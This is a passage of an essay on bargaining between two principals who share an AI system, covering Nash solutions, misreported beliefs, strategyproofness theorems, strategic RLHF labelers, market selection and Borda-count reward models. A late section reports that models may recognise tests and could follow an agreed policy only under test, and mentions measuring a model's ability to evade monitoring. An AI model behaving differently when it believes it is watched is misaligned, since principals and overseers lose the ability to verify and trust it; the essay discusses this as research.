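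The race also goes beyond the simpler case Nash considered, in which nobody can affect the other person's well-being without that person's consent. Alice can't race for the cake without affecting Bob, and a state that rushes to build a powerful AI system affects its rivals whether they consent or not. Each side's expectations without a deal then depend on what it thinks the other would do, and the two sides may disagree about that too.

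### A dispute that no observation can settle

Only what the robot observes can shift the weights after Alice and Bob sign. The robot will see the colour of the cake, so it can settle a bet on the colour. But signing calls off the race, so the robot can never observe who would have won, and a clause that gave that person more cake could never take effect. Alice's and Bob's beliefs about the race affect the disagreement point, and through it the starting weights, but have no effect after that.

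Mistakes about the two questions therefore have different consequences. Alice will probably lose the cake if she is too confident about red, but if she is too confident about the race, she gets better terms and Bob can never show that she would have lost. In the example where she expected 25 without a deal and Bob expected 10, her alternative reduced Bob's expected utility from 27 to 23.

Suppose Alice and Bob agree that a short time trial, which costs nothing, would have the same winner as the race. The robot can then skip the race and give the whole cake to the winner of the trial. If each is 90% sure of winning, this policy is worth 27 to each, compared with 22 for a race that costs 5. If each is 95% sure and the race is free, the trial and the race are both worth 28.5, so any cost of racing would make the trial better.

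The robot would still be settling a bet on the trial. The loser could keep insisting that the race would have gone differently, but would already have agreed to give up the cake. Two states could try something similar by comparing the AI systems they have already built, but they would have to reveal secrets, and the state that is behind today might still expect to overtake the other.

### Limits tied to a measurement

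AI companies are discussing an agreement that also has contingent terms, though these would be promises between firms rather than a policy for a machine to carry out. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests that developers compare their models by *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the plan, in which each lab would commit not to cross a common limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

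Labs with different expectations could both sign such terms. A lab that expects good monitoring soon would expect only a short wait, and one that doubts it would value the limit for as long as the doubt lasted. Their disagreement point, the outcome if they reach no agreement, is continued competition. A lab that expects to win that competition has less reason to accept a limit. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman discussed shared limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they argue that shared rules would keep cautious labs from falling behind, and say that OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". They have not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a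 lab that broke it.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in December but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on perplexity, which are summarised in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). One is that a lab could change its training so that measured perplexity got worse while the model stayed just as capable, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make the same objection in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They argue that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and that it would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. They still think the proposal would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing development.

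The colour bet does not have this weakness because neither Alice nor Bob can change the colour of the cake. If Alice could dye it red for free, the bet would be worth 30 to her, and Bob should refuse it no matter how sure he was that the cake was green.

Perplexity can also mislead when nobody is cheating. It measures how well a model learns to predict text in the first stage of training, but not what the model gains from later practice at solving problems. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 but scored lower on Anthropic's index of general capability (137 against 149). A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first. For this reason, Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. More measures would make the agreement harder to game but would also give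 the labs more to negotiate over.

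## Will the principals report their beliefs and values truthfully?

Critch assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs, so neither can lie about them. A real robot would have to work from what they report, and Alice can get more cake by lying.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights. Bob honestly reports that red is 10% likely. Alice is 90% sure of red but reports 50%. As before, the robot gives someone the whole cake if that person's weight is more than twice the other's, and otherwise cuts it in half.

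| Alice reports for red | Weights if red (Alice : Bob) | Weights if green (Alice : Bob) | Policy | Alice truly expects | Bob truly expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 : 1 | 1 : 9 | all to Alice if red, all to Bob if green | 27 | 27 |
| 50% | 5 : 1 | 5 : 9 | all to Alice if red, half each if green | 29 | 18 |

If the cake is red, Alice still has five times Bob's weight, so she gets all of it, as she would have if she had been honest. If it is green, Bob has only 1.8 times her weight, so the robot cuts it in half. By her true beliefs, Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27. Bob expects 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18 instead of 27.

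The more likely a principal says an event is, the more weight the policy gives them if it happens, and Alice's reports for red and green must add up to 100%. Bob reports only 10% for red, so Alice needs to report just over 20% to get all of a red cake, and reporting her honest 90% gets her nothing more. If she reports more than 45% for green instead of her honest 10%, she also gets half of a green cake. Any report between 20% and 55% for red therefore gets her both. The lie is hard to spot because it makes her sound less confident than she is.

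Bob can do the same. If both report 50%, they appear to agree, and the robot cuts the cake in half whatever its colour, which is worth 20 to each. Suppose each must report either the truth or 50%. Each does better by reporting 50%, whether the other is honest (29 instead of 27) or lies (20 instead of 18). So both lie, and each gets 7 less than if both had been honest. Choosing the policy by the Nash solution doesn't remove the incentive to lie. If both would get nothing without an agreement and Bob is honest, Alice can still get 29 by reporting 40%.

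Alice can also lie about her values. With equal weights, multiplying her reported utilities by ten has the same effect as reporting 50%, and multiplying them by twenty gets her the whole cake whatever its colour. The Nash solution ignores scale, so exaggerating this way doesn't help her, but she can still lie about how much she likes half a cake. Suppose both think red and green equally likely, and she says that half a cake is worth 11 to her when it is really worth 20. The Nash solution then gives her the whole cake 21% of the time and otherwise splits it. Measured by their true utilities, Alice expects 22.1 and Bob expects 15.8.

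A principal can gain just as much by exaggerating its outside option. Suppose neither Alice nor Bob could get any cake alone, but Alice says she could get 25 by leaving. If Bob believes her and admits that he has no alternative, the Nash solution moves from the colour bet to the policy worth 29 to her and 18 to him. If both say they could get 28 by leaving, no policy gives each of them that much, so they give up a bet worth 27 to each.

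### What the general theorems rule out

The *revelation principle* limits what any negotiating procedure can achieve, including one with several rounds of offers or a mediator. Suppose the principals play some negotiating game, each using the best strategy given the other's. A mediator could instead ask for their private information, work out what those strategies would have led to, and carry out the result. Neither principal would then gain by lying to the mediator if the other was honest. The principle applies to policies, cardinal utilities and lotteries, and does not need a common prior, but the mediator must be able to commit to the rule. So to find out what any negotiation could achieve, we need to study only *incentive-compatible* procedures, under which no principal gains by misreporting if the other is honest.

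The theorems about voting use a stricter standard. A rule is *strategyproof* if honesty is best for each person whatever the others report. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that a strategyproof rule must be a dictatorship if it doesn't use chance, can produce at least three outcomes, and must handle every possible ranking of them. Their theorem doesn't apply to the robot because, as Bahel and Sprumont point out in *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts* (2020), people who maximise expected utility can have only some of the possible rankings of policies. For example, Alice could never rank the colour bet above getting the whole cake whatever its colour.

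Lotteries allow a little more. A theorem of Hylland's covers rules that use cardinal utilities and choose lotteries whose odds everyone agrees on. Suppose such a rule is strategyproof and *unanimous*, so that it chooses an outcome whenever that outcome is everyone's favourite. If there are at least three outcomes and people may value them in any way, the rule must be a *random dictatorship*, which picks a person with fixed odds and gives that person their favourite. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof. If Alice and Bob agreed that the colours were equally likely, the robot would have to draw lots for the whole cake. An even draw is worth 15 to each, while the half split, the second choice of both, is worth 20.

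Strategyproof rules, under which no principal can gain by lying, can make use of differences in belief. One rule in Bahel and Sprumont's paper gives Alice control of whichever colour she thinks more likely and Bob control of the other. Another gives Alice green and Bob red by default, but swaps the colours if both want to. Given their actual beliefs, either rule produces the colour bet, which is worth 27 to each of them.

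Strategyproofness can leave both Alice and Bob worse off when they agree about the colour. Bahel and Sprumont prove that a strategyproof and unanimous rule must always choose somebody's favourite outcome, so it can never choose the half split for Alice and Bob. If both thought red 60% likely, the default rule would give Alice the green cake and Bob the red one. She would expect 12 and he would expect 18, although the half split would give each of them 20. A rule that is both strategyproof and ex ante Pareto-optimal for all possible beliefs and values must be a dictatorship.

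Reported beliefs are also harder to use when the available options depend on what happens. Suppose a Nobel-level discovery would open up new research projects, and the AI laboratory controls the shared computing time in whichever case it reports as more likely, discovery or no discovery. The laboratory might then report that a discovery is more likely even if it doubted this, because it would value control more after a discovery. Bahel and Sprumont show that a strategyproof and unanimous rule can use beliefs to assign control only among events in which the same options are available.

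Alice and Bob's preferences are less varied than these theorems allow, since everyone knows that each wants more cake. Results about dividing goods suggest that this restriction may not be enough to avoid an impossibility. In *Strategy-proofness versus efficiency on restricted domains*, Schummer finds that efficiency and strategyproofness together imply dictatorship for two people dividing goods, even if their preferences are linear. In *Strategy-proofness versus efficiency in exchange economies*, Ju (2001) extends the impossibility to risk sharing between two risk-averse people, which is close to the cake problem.

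The people who use a strategyproof rule may also not be convinced that honesty is best. Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts*, require honesty to be *obviously* best, meaning that its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of lying. Among unanimous rules, only dictatorships meet this requirement. If Alice didn't know what Bob wanted, honesty wouldn't be obviously best for her. If she honestly chose red, he might do something terrible with a green cake, and if she lied and chose green, he might want her to have the red one too. Alice doesn't have this worry because she knows what Bob wants, but two states that are unsure of each other's aims could.

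Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied a buyer and a seller bargaining over one item. Each knows their own value for the item but not the other's. The two values are drawn independently from distributions that both people know, and the ranges of these values overlap. Both are risk-neutral, either can walk away, and nobody else puts in money. Under these conditions, no incentive-compatible procedure leads them to trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the best such procedure leads them to trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least ¼, and it achieves 84% of the possible gains from trade.

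This theorem allows cardinal utilities and lotteries, but it does not cover the cake because it assumes payments in money and a shared view of how likely each value is. It better fits two companies bargaining over the price of joining a shared security service when neither knows how well the other could do alone. Some deals that would benefit both companies will then fail, however well they design the talks.

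Two extensions of Nash's theory give rules for choosing among imperfect agreements. Harsanyi and Selten (1972) treat a confident Alice and an unsure Alice as different *types* of the same bargainer. They choose the equilibrium of a bargaining game that maximizes the product of the gains of every type on both sides, with each gain raised to the power of that type's probability. Myerson (1984) uses axioms to derive an incentive-compatible agreement that is efficient and fair when measured in utilities adjusted for how much is lost by deterring lies. Both theories apply to policies, cardinal utilities and lotteries, but only if someone can specify the possible types and their probabilities.

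### Paying for honesty

A *proper scoring rule* scores forecasts so that honesty gives the highest expected score. Under one such rule, the score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The robot multiplies Alice's weight by this probability, which adds her score to the logarithm of her weight. She would therefore be honest if she wanted to maximise the expected logarithm of her weight. But she wants cake, and she gets the same amount whether her weight is five times Bob's or nine times.

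A separate penalty can offset the temptation. Suppose the robot fines Alice *K* times the square of the probability she gave to the wrong colour, and that she measures the fine in the same units as cake. A report of *r* instead of her true 90% raises her expected fine by

$$K(0.9-r)^2.$$

Alice can gain 2 units from the policy by reporting just under 55%, so *K* must be at least 2/0.35², or about 16.3. If she reported honestly and the cake turned out to be green, she would then pay a fine of about 13 on top of losing the cake. If the fines go to the other principal, they amount to a second bet almost half as large as the first.

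When the policy responds gradually to reports, no finite fine makes Alice completely honest. Suppose she and Bob have logarithmic utility and again divide $100 in proportion to the probability each gave to the colour that occurs. If Bob is honest and there is no fine, Alice does best by reporting a 63% chance of red. She then gets $86 if the colour is red and $29 if it is green, instead of the $90 and $10 she would get by being honest. For a very small lie, her gain is proportional to the size of the lie, but the expected fine is proportional to its square, so some small lie always benefits her, though larger fines make that lie smaller.

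A scoring rule also needs an observed outcome, and there won't be one if the dispute is about a race that the agreement prevents. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes methods such as *peer prediction* and the *Bayesian truth serum*, which use payments to elicit honest opinions when nobody can observe the truth. These methods compare each person's answer with other people's, and their standard versions assume a common prior, so they don't suit two principals who disagree because their priors differ.

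Another approach is to charge each principal for the loss they impose on the other. Without Alice, the robot would give Bob the whole cake, which is worth 30 to him. The colour bet is worth 27 to him, so Alice pays 3. Bob pays 3 for the same reason, and each is left with 24. If Alice reports 50%, the robot chooses "all to Alice if red, half each if green", because its total by the reported beliefs is 43, against 42 for the bet. Bob's expected utility falls to 18, so Alice pays 12 of her 29 and is left with 17 instead of 24. Under this rule, reporting truthfully is best for Alice whatever Bob reports.

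The 6 units Alice and Bob pay have to go to an outsider, because either might lie to increase a payment they received. This waste can also prevent a deal. If each could get 25 by leaving, both would reject the 24, even though the bet itself is worth 27. *Strategy-proofness and Pareto-efficiency in quasi-linear exchange economies* (Goswami, Mitra and Sen, 2014) proves that, in one setting with money, any strategyproof rule for two people that wastes nothing is dictatorial. The method also assumes that an extra unit of money is worth the same to each of them however much they already have. If that were true, they would also want to bet all their money on the colour.

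### Checking reports, or asking for less

Alice's past forecasts show whether she is accurate but don't show whether she is sincere. A red cake does not prove that she was lying when she said 50%. What a principal said or did when something else was at stake is better evidence of sincerity. Like Alice, a confident laboratory may gain by understating how likely a discovery is. If it has told investors that a discovery is almost certain but tells the health service that the chance is even, the health service can ask why. But the laboratory may have exaggerated to the investors, so the comparison shows only that one of the statements is wrong. Old statements are more useful than recent ones because a principal who expects a negotiation can prepare a record for it.

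The principals can also agree to report less. Under the rule that swaps the colours by consent, each reports only which colour is more likely, so neither can gain by misreporting a percentage. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses a classical result that explains why nobody can gain by lying under some rules. Such a rule, called strategyproof, in effect offers each person a menu that depends only on what the others report, and gives that person their favourite item on it. When Bob reports 10%, the menu Alice can choose from by varying her report includes both the bet and the policy worth 29 to her. If she reports honestly, the robot gives her the bet, which is not her favourite, so she has a reason to lie.

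Coarser reports about values help less. Dutta and colleagues show that rules other than random dictatorships become possible if people cannot distinguish very small differences in utility. As the smallest difference they can distinguish shrinks towards zero, these rules approach random dictatorships.

### Strategic feedback in AI training

AI developers face a version of this problem when they use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers have recently studied what happens if these people, called labelers, try to pull the model towards their own tastes. This work concerns misreported values rather than beliefs, since labelers don't report probabilities.

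*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two labelers who each care about a different quality. Response A has half a unit of each quality, and response B has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. A method that estimates the labelers' utilities and adds them up prefers A, by 1 to 0.75. If the first labeler pretends to dislike the second quality, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins, which gives that labeler 0.75 instead of 0.5. In the worst case, a single strategic labeler can reduce the total value the method achieves to almost nothing.

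Making the method strategyproof is also costly. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* labelers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total in the worst case, however much data it has. They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much each labeler values each quality and takes the median for each quality separately. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable values consistent with the data. A labeler who is already above the median can't raise it by exaggerating. With *d* qualities and *n* comparisons per labeler, the most that anyone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(*d*/*n*), and the loss compared with the best policy is on the order of

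$$\sqrt{d/k}+k\sqrt{d/n}.$$

(These expressions leave out constants, logarithms and factors for how well the comparisons cover the possible policies.)

The first term is small only if there are many more labelers than qualities, so the guarantee is weak for two principals. The method also assumes that the developer can adjust each quality independently. Dividing a cake violates this assumption, because giving Alice more leaves less for Bob.

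Wojtowicz and colleagues keep labelers from gaining by exaggeration with voting rules that ignore how strongly they feel. Each labeler votes for one response in each pair, and extra votes can never make a response less likely to win. Every such rule is strategyproof if labelers' utilities are weighted sums of known features. One version picks a labeler at random for each question and follows that person's choice. A single model that answers with the right amount of randomness can match the average effect of this random choice, exactly or as closely as one likes.

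This rule can lose almost all possible welfare when a few people care intensely about something and most people weakly prefer the opposite. The researchers tested it on data about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI responses, and found only a limited loss because such extreme conflicts did not occur. But it still left some of the 2,387 people who had compared AI responses worse off than a model that chose at random would have.

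Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's answers, is strategyproof if labelers always choose the response they prefer and the training questions are representative of later use. This is compatible with the example of the two labelers, where the method estimates each person's utilities separately and takes more consistent choices as a sign of a stronger preference. If each answer counts only as a vote, labelers cannot exaggerate.

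Developers could also train a neural network to find a rule that leaves principals little to gain from lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews this approach, which researchers have used mainly for auctions. During training, one algorithm searches for profitable lies and another adjusts the rule to make them less profitable. But the search can miss the most profitable lies, and stronger searches have found profitable lies under some rules that looked safe in training. A principal with a lot at stake in the policy would have a strong reason to search harder than the training algorithm did.

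## Will the agreement hold once the bets are settled?

Suppose Alice and Bob have reported their beliefs honestly and signed the agreement. Once the robot starts work, every observation shifts weight towards whichever of them predicted it better. If the robot runs for years, a small difference in belief can leave one of them with almost no influence.

### How fast the weights move

Suppose the robot watches repeated tosses of a coin. Alice thinks each toss has a 60% chance of landing heads, and Bob thinks 50%. If they start with equal weights, then after *h* heads and *t* tails the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is

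$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.5}\right)^{h}\left(\frac{0.4}{0.5}\right)^{t}.$$

If 60% of the tosses land heads, the ratio after 100 tosses is about 7.5, so Alice has 0.88 of the weight. After 500 tosses the ratio is about 23,600, and she has more than 0.9999. If the chance of heads really is 60%, Bob still has an 18% chance of having more weight than Alice after 100 tosses, but only about a 1% chance after 500.

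Suppose the robot now divides a new cake after every toss. As before, it gives someone the whole cake when that person's weight is more than twice the other's. If heads come up at a steady 60%, Alice reaches that point on the 35th toss, and soon afterwards Bob stops getting any cake. If they instead divided $100 after every toss and both had logarithmic utility, each person's share would equal their weight. Bob would get $12 after the 100th toss and less than half a cent after the 500th.

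Alice can gain almost all the weight even if her forecast is wrong. If 56% of the tosses land heads, she would have about 98% of the weight after 1,000 tosses, even though the average of the two forecasts, 55%, is closer to the truth than hers. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* likewise criticizes models in which the most accurate trader ends up with everything, because they lose the accuracy that comes from balancing opposite biases.

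### What happens to traders who predict badly

Economists call this drift *market selection*. *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) proved that among traders who discount the future at the same rate and choose how much to save, those who predict accurately drive out those who don't. *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended the result to every Pareto-optimal division of resources, whether or not a market produced it.

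Blume and Easley explain why in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007). Alice is certain that the share of heads will approach 60% over an endless run of tosses, and Bob is certain that it will approach 50%. Each considers the futures the other expects impossible, and will trade away everything they would have in those futures for more in the ones they expect themselves. At most one of them is right, and if it is Alice, Bob has already traded away his entire share of what actually happens.

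The result holds only if the total that people divide stays within fixed bounds and they are equally patient. If Alice valued the money from each toss 4% less than the money from the one before, and Bob only 1% less, his patience would outweigh her better forecasts, and she would lose everything instead of him.

Attitudes to risk affect only how fast Bob's share shrinks. If Alice and Bob were more cautious, with a marginal utility of 1/*c*² instead of 1/*c*, the ratio of their shares would be the square root of the ratio of their weights. Bob would still get $27 after 100 tosses, but less than $1 after 500.

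Learning slows the loss much more. Suppose Bob starts by treating every chance of heads as equally plausible and updates after each toss. After 500 tosses he would still have about 5% of the weight, instead of 0.004%, but he would lose it in the end. Blume and Easley report that among people who learn by Bayes' rule and haven't ruled out the truth, the market favours those with fewer unknowns to learn, and Alice has none.

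Market selection can fail when people can't trade on every event. Optimists may then push prices so high that accurate traders spend now, save too little and lose their wealth. This exception gives Bob little protection, because the robot's policy can respond to everything it observes.

### A robot on a frozen lake

A 2018 experiment by Desai and colleagues seems to be the only published test of a robot that shifts weights in this way. Their simulated robot crosses a frozen lake laid out as a grid. One principal wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so each move has a 20% chance of taking the robot to the wrong square.

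In the first run, every move succeeded. The robot set off towards goal 2, but each success multiplied the first principal's relative weight by 1.25 (1/0.8). After eight successes that weight had grown sixfold, and at frame 9 the robot turned towards goal 1. In the second run the ice was slippery, and the first move failed. The first principal had given failure zero probability, so that principal's weight immediately fell to zero, as it would for any principal who was certain of something that turned out to be false.

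To see when a losing principal might be tempted to stop cooperating, Desai and colleagues also estimated the reward the loser expected at each step, by averaging the results of 100 simulations of the world the loser believed in. In the first run, the loser believed the ice was slippery and kept expecting the robot to slip, so the estimate stayed high until frame 9 and then fell sharply. In the second run, the loser knew at once that the robot would never reach goal 1. The simulated principals had no way to leave, so the experiment doesn't show whether real ones would.

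### Why the loser wants to renegotiate

Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob has nothing to offer Alice in return for better terms. The robot is about to give her the whole cake, and any change that helped him would hurt her. More generally, at any stage of a Pareto-optimal policy, no change to the rest of the policy would be better for both principals by their updated beliefs, as long as both have some weight. So Bob can reopen the terms only by threatening something, such as switching the robot off or building his own. Critch and Russell suggest that contracts which openly settle bets could make negotiations more successful, provided the principals are still willing to uphold them afterwards.

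Bob may not want to leave the agreement right away. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, he is getting no cake, but if he still thinks the coin is fair, he expects to share cakes again after about 65 more tosses and to get whole ones after about 133. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar trader in a simulated market, who thinks an event with a 50% chance has a 55% chance. After 100 periods, this trader owes about three years' income on average, but blames bad luck and expects to prosper. Bob is more likely to leave if he changes his mind about the coin, because he then expects nothing more from the robot.

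Suppose that whoever loses the colour bet can leave after seeing the cake and get something worth 10 elsewhere. If the bet gives the loser nothing, the loser will leave. Now suppose the robot can cut slices of any size, and their value rises linearly between the values we already have for no cake, half a cake and a whole one. A quarter of the cake is then worth 10 and three quarters are worth 25, so if the loser gets a quarter, neither has a reason to leave. Before they see the cake, each expects 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5 instead of 27. The freedom to leave later therefore lowers each one's expected value at signing by 3.5.

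We can build this limit into the formula for the weights from Critch's theorem, which assumes that nobody leaves. Principal *j*'s weight at history *h<sub>i</sub>* becomes

$$\big(w^j+m^j(h_i)\big)\;\mathbb{P}^j\big(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i})\big).$$

The extra term *m* starts at zero, rises just enough to keep principal *j* whenever *j* would otherwise leave, and never falls. After a red cake, Bob's weight would normally be one ninth of Alice's. To keep him, the agreement must raise it to half of Alice's, the lowest weight at which the robot is willing to cut him a slice. The robot also has a reason to avoid situations in which a principal would want to leave.

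### Is it fair to the loser?

Bob enjoys cake as much after 500 tosses as he did before the first. Many people would say that his interests should not count for less just because he misjudged a coin.

The usual reply is that Bob chose the terms, accepting less in the futures he thought unlikely in return for more in those he thought likely. If the coin had been fair, he would have been the one getting whole cakes. Critch points out that principals who refuse to let priorities shift give up gains that both could have had. Alice can also fairly object if Bob would have kept his winnings but now wants his stake back.

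This reply is convincing for a single cake but weaker for an agreement that runs for years, because the belief that makes Bob lose his cakes also made the terms look safe to him. When he signed, he thought he had about a 1% chance of being behind after 500 tosses. If the chance of heads is really 60%, his chance of being behind was about 99%. He consented to a risk but badly misjudged its size. Bankruptcy law similarly gives relief to people who freely took on debts they could not repay.

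Some principals are also better placed to forecast than others. A state with better intelligence agencies would gain weight year after year, for reasons unrelated to what either population needs.

### What a guaranteed minimum costs

Alice and Bob could agree that neither will ever get less than a certain amount. If the loser of the colour bet gets a slice worth *g* (up to 20), the winner gets 30 − *g*/2, because a small slice is worth twice as much to someone with no cake as to someone who already has most of it. At signing, each expects

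$$0.9\left(30-\frac{g}{2}\right)+0.1\,g=27-0.35\,g.$$

| Guaranteed share | Loser gets | Winner gets | Each expects at signing | Total, whatever the colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| one eighth | 5 | 27.5 | 25.25 | 32.5 |
| one quarter | 10 | 25 | 23.5 | 35 |
| three eighths | 15 | 22.5 | 21.75 | 37.5 |
| one half | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Each unit of guaranteed value lowers expected utility by 0.35 units for both of them, or by less if they are less sure of the colour. This loss exists only when measured by their own contradictory beliefs, because their total utility rises with the guarantee whatever the colour is.

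A guarantee need not prevent a deal. If each principal expected 22 without a deal, they would still sign one with a guarantee worth up to about 14, or a little over a third of the cake.

However, neither is likely to ask for a guarantee. Alice would expect to lose 4.5 from a guarantee of 10 for Bob alone, while Bob would expect to gain only 1, since he thinks he has a one in ten chance of needing it. The demand is more likely to come from a regulator, the citizens the principals represent, or a principal who fears the other will leave.

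The agreement should guarantee cake rather than weight. If it guaranteed Bob at least 20% of the weight, he could still get no cake. Slowing the weights down would only delay the problem. For example, if the robot used the square root of each likelihood, Alice would still reach the same weight after twice as many tosses.

Blume and colleagues draw the same distinction between two ways of restricting a market. A tax on trades slows a mistaken trader's losses, while a limit on borrowing caps them. In one of their simulations, a mistaken trader who could borrow up to sixteen years' average income ended up consuming 28% of the total on average. With a limit of two years' income, the trader consumed 48%.

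### Tampering with the evidence

A principal can also cheat after signing by interfering with what the robot observes. If the cake is green, Alice gains 30 by making it look red to the robot. Suppose Bob thinks she has a chance *q* of succeeding if the cake is green. The bet is then worth 27(1 − *q*) to him, so he should insist on the half split if *q* is above about 26%.

In a long series of observations, falsifying a few can change the weights a lot. If 55 of 100 tosses land heads, Alice and Bob have almost equal weights. If Alice can get the robot to record five of the tails as heads, her weight rises to 88%.

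The theorem does not cover this kind of cheating. In the model, a principal's probabilities for what the robot will see can depend on the robot's actions but not on its policy. But the policy gives Alice her reason to disguise the cake.

A guaranteed minimum reduces the incentive to cheat too, because it narrows the gap between winning and losing. With a guaranteed quarter of the cake, Alice gains 15 from a successful fraud instead of 30. The principals can also restrict their bets to events that neither of them can influence, or require several independent sensors to agree. Each restriction rules out some bets that both principals would have liked to make.

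### Will the system carry out the policy?

Even if nobody tampers with the evidence, the robot might not do what Alice and Bob agreed. Under the half split, Bob would notice at once if he got less than half a cake. Under the colour bet, if he gets nothing, he can't tell whether the cake was red or the robot didn't follow the agreement unless he saw the cake. To check the robot after a long history, he would need a full record of the observations and a way to recalculate the weights. Testing the robot beforehand would not rule this problem out, since a policy covers far more possible histories than anyone could try.

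Developers of current AI systems can't yet rule out such failures with confidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have undiscovered misalignment that is severe and pervasive. It also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A system that can tell a test from a real negotiation could follow the agreed policy only in tests.

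Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Their main reason for thinking the risk low would not reassure two states planning to share a very powerful system, because its capabilities would not be limited in the same way.

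Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing. If one of the principals built the shared system, the other would want a reviewer who could examine the system directly and publish without the builder's approval.

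## What happens when only votes or rankings are collected?

Alice and Bob's robot needs both owners' probabilities and utilities to settle a bet between them. Most group decision procedures collect much less information. Voters in an election submit a choice or a ranking, and the labelers who help train AI models usually say only which of two answers they prefer.

### Arrow's theorem and what utilities add

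Kenneth Arrow looked for a rule that would turn any set of individual rankings into one group ranking, and set two conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must prefer it too. And the group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, not on where they place a third. Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, only a dictatorship meets both conditions. (The second condition has the same name as Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives, but Nash's axiom is about removing options that the rule did not choose.)

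Majority voting on each pair of options meets both conditions but doesn't always produce a ranking. If three people rank the options XYZ, YZX and ZXY, then two of them prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X.

Rankings also leave out information that Alice and Bob would want the robot to have. Alice ranks a whole cake for herself first, an even split second and a whole cake for Bob last, and Bob's ranking is the reverse. They would submit the same ballots whether half a cake was worth 20 to each of them or only 11. A fair coin toss for the whole cake is worth 15 to each, so both prefer the split if half a cake is worth 20 and the toss if it is worth 11. A rule that sees only the ballots has to make the same choice in both cases, so whether it picks the split or the toss, there is one case where both owners would have preferred the other.

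Collecting utilities solves this second problem but does not by itself avoid Arrow's impossibility. Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility remains if utilities can't be compared between people. Harsanyi's weighted sum avoids it because the weights put everyone's utilities on a common scale. Nash's bargaining solution avoids it by violating Arrow's second condition, since it ranks any two agreements by how much each person gains over a third option, the disagreement point.

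### A reward model as a voting rule

In RLHF, developers use labelers' choices to fit a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score, and then train the AI model to produce answers that score highly. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of a labeler preferring answer *y* to answer *z* depends on the difference between their scores:

$$\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}.$$

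If labelers want different things, no single set of scores describes them all, and the best fit is a compromise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain which compromise it is. With unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, the best fit satisfies

$$\operatorname{average}_z\;\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)=\operatorname{average}_z\;P(y\succ z)$$

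for every answer *y*, where *P* is the share of labelers who prefer *y* to *z*, and *z* ranges over the answers that labelers might compare with it. The right-hand side is how often *y* wins, which is its score under the *Borda count*, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of *r*(*y*) for every answer. The reward model therefore ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does. An and Du point out that developers apply this rule even when they mean to take no position on how to combine people's views.

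The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them, but its result also depends on which other answers are available. Suppose labelers rank three answers, X, Y and Z. 60% rank X first and the other 40% rank it last, while 75% prefer Y to Z. X wins. If the developer adds a paraphrase of Z that labelers like exactly as much as Z, Y wins instead.

| Answers compared | X wins | Y wins | Z wins |
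|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 60% | 57.5% | 32.5% |
| X, Y, Z and a paraphrase of Z | 60% | 63.3% | 38.3% |

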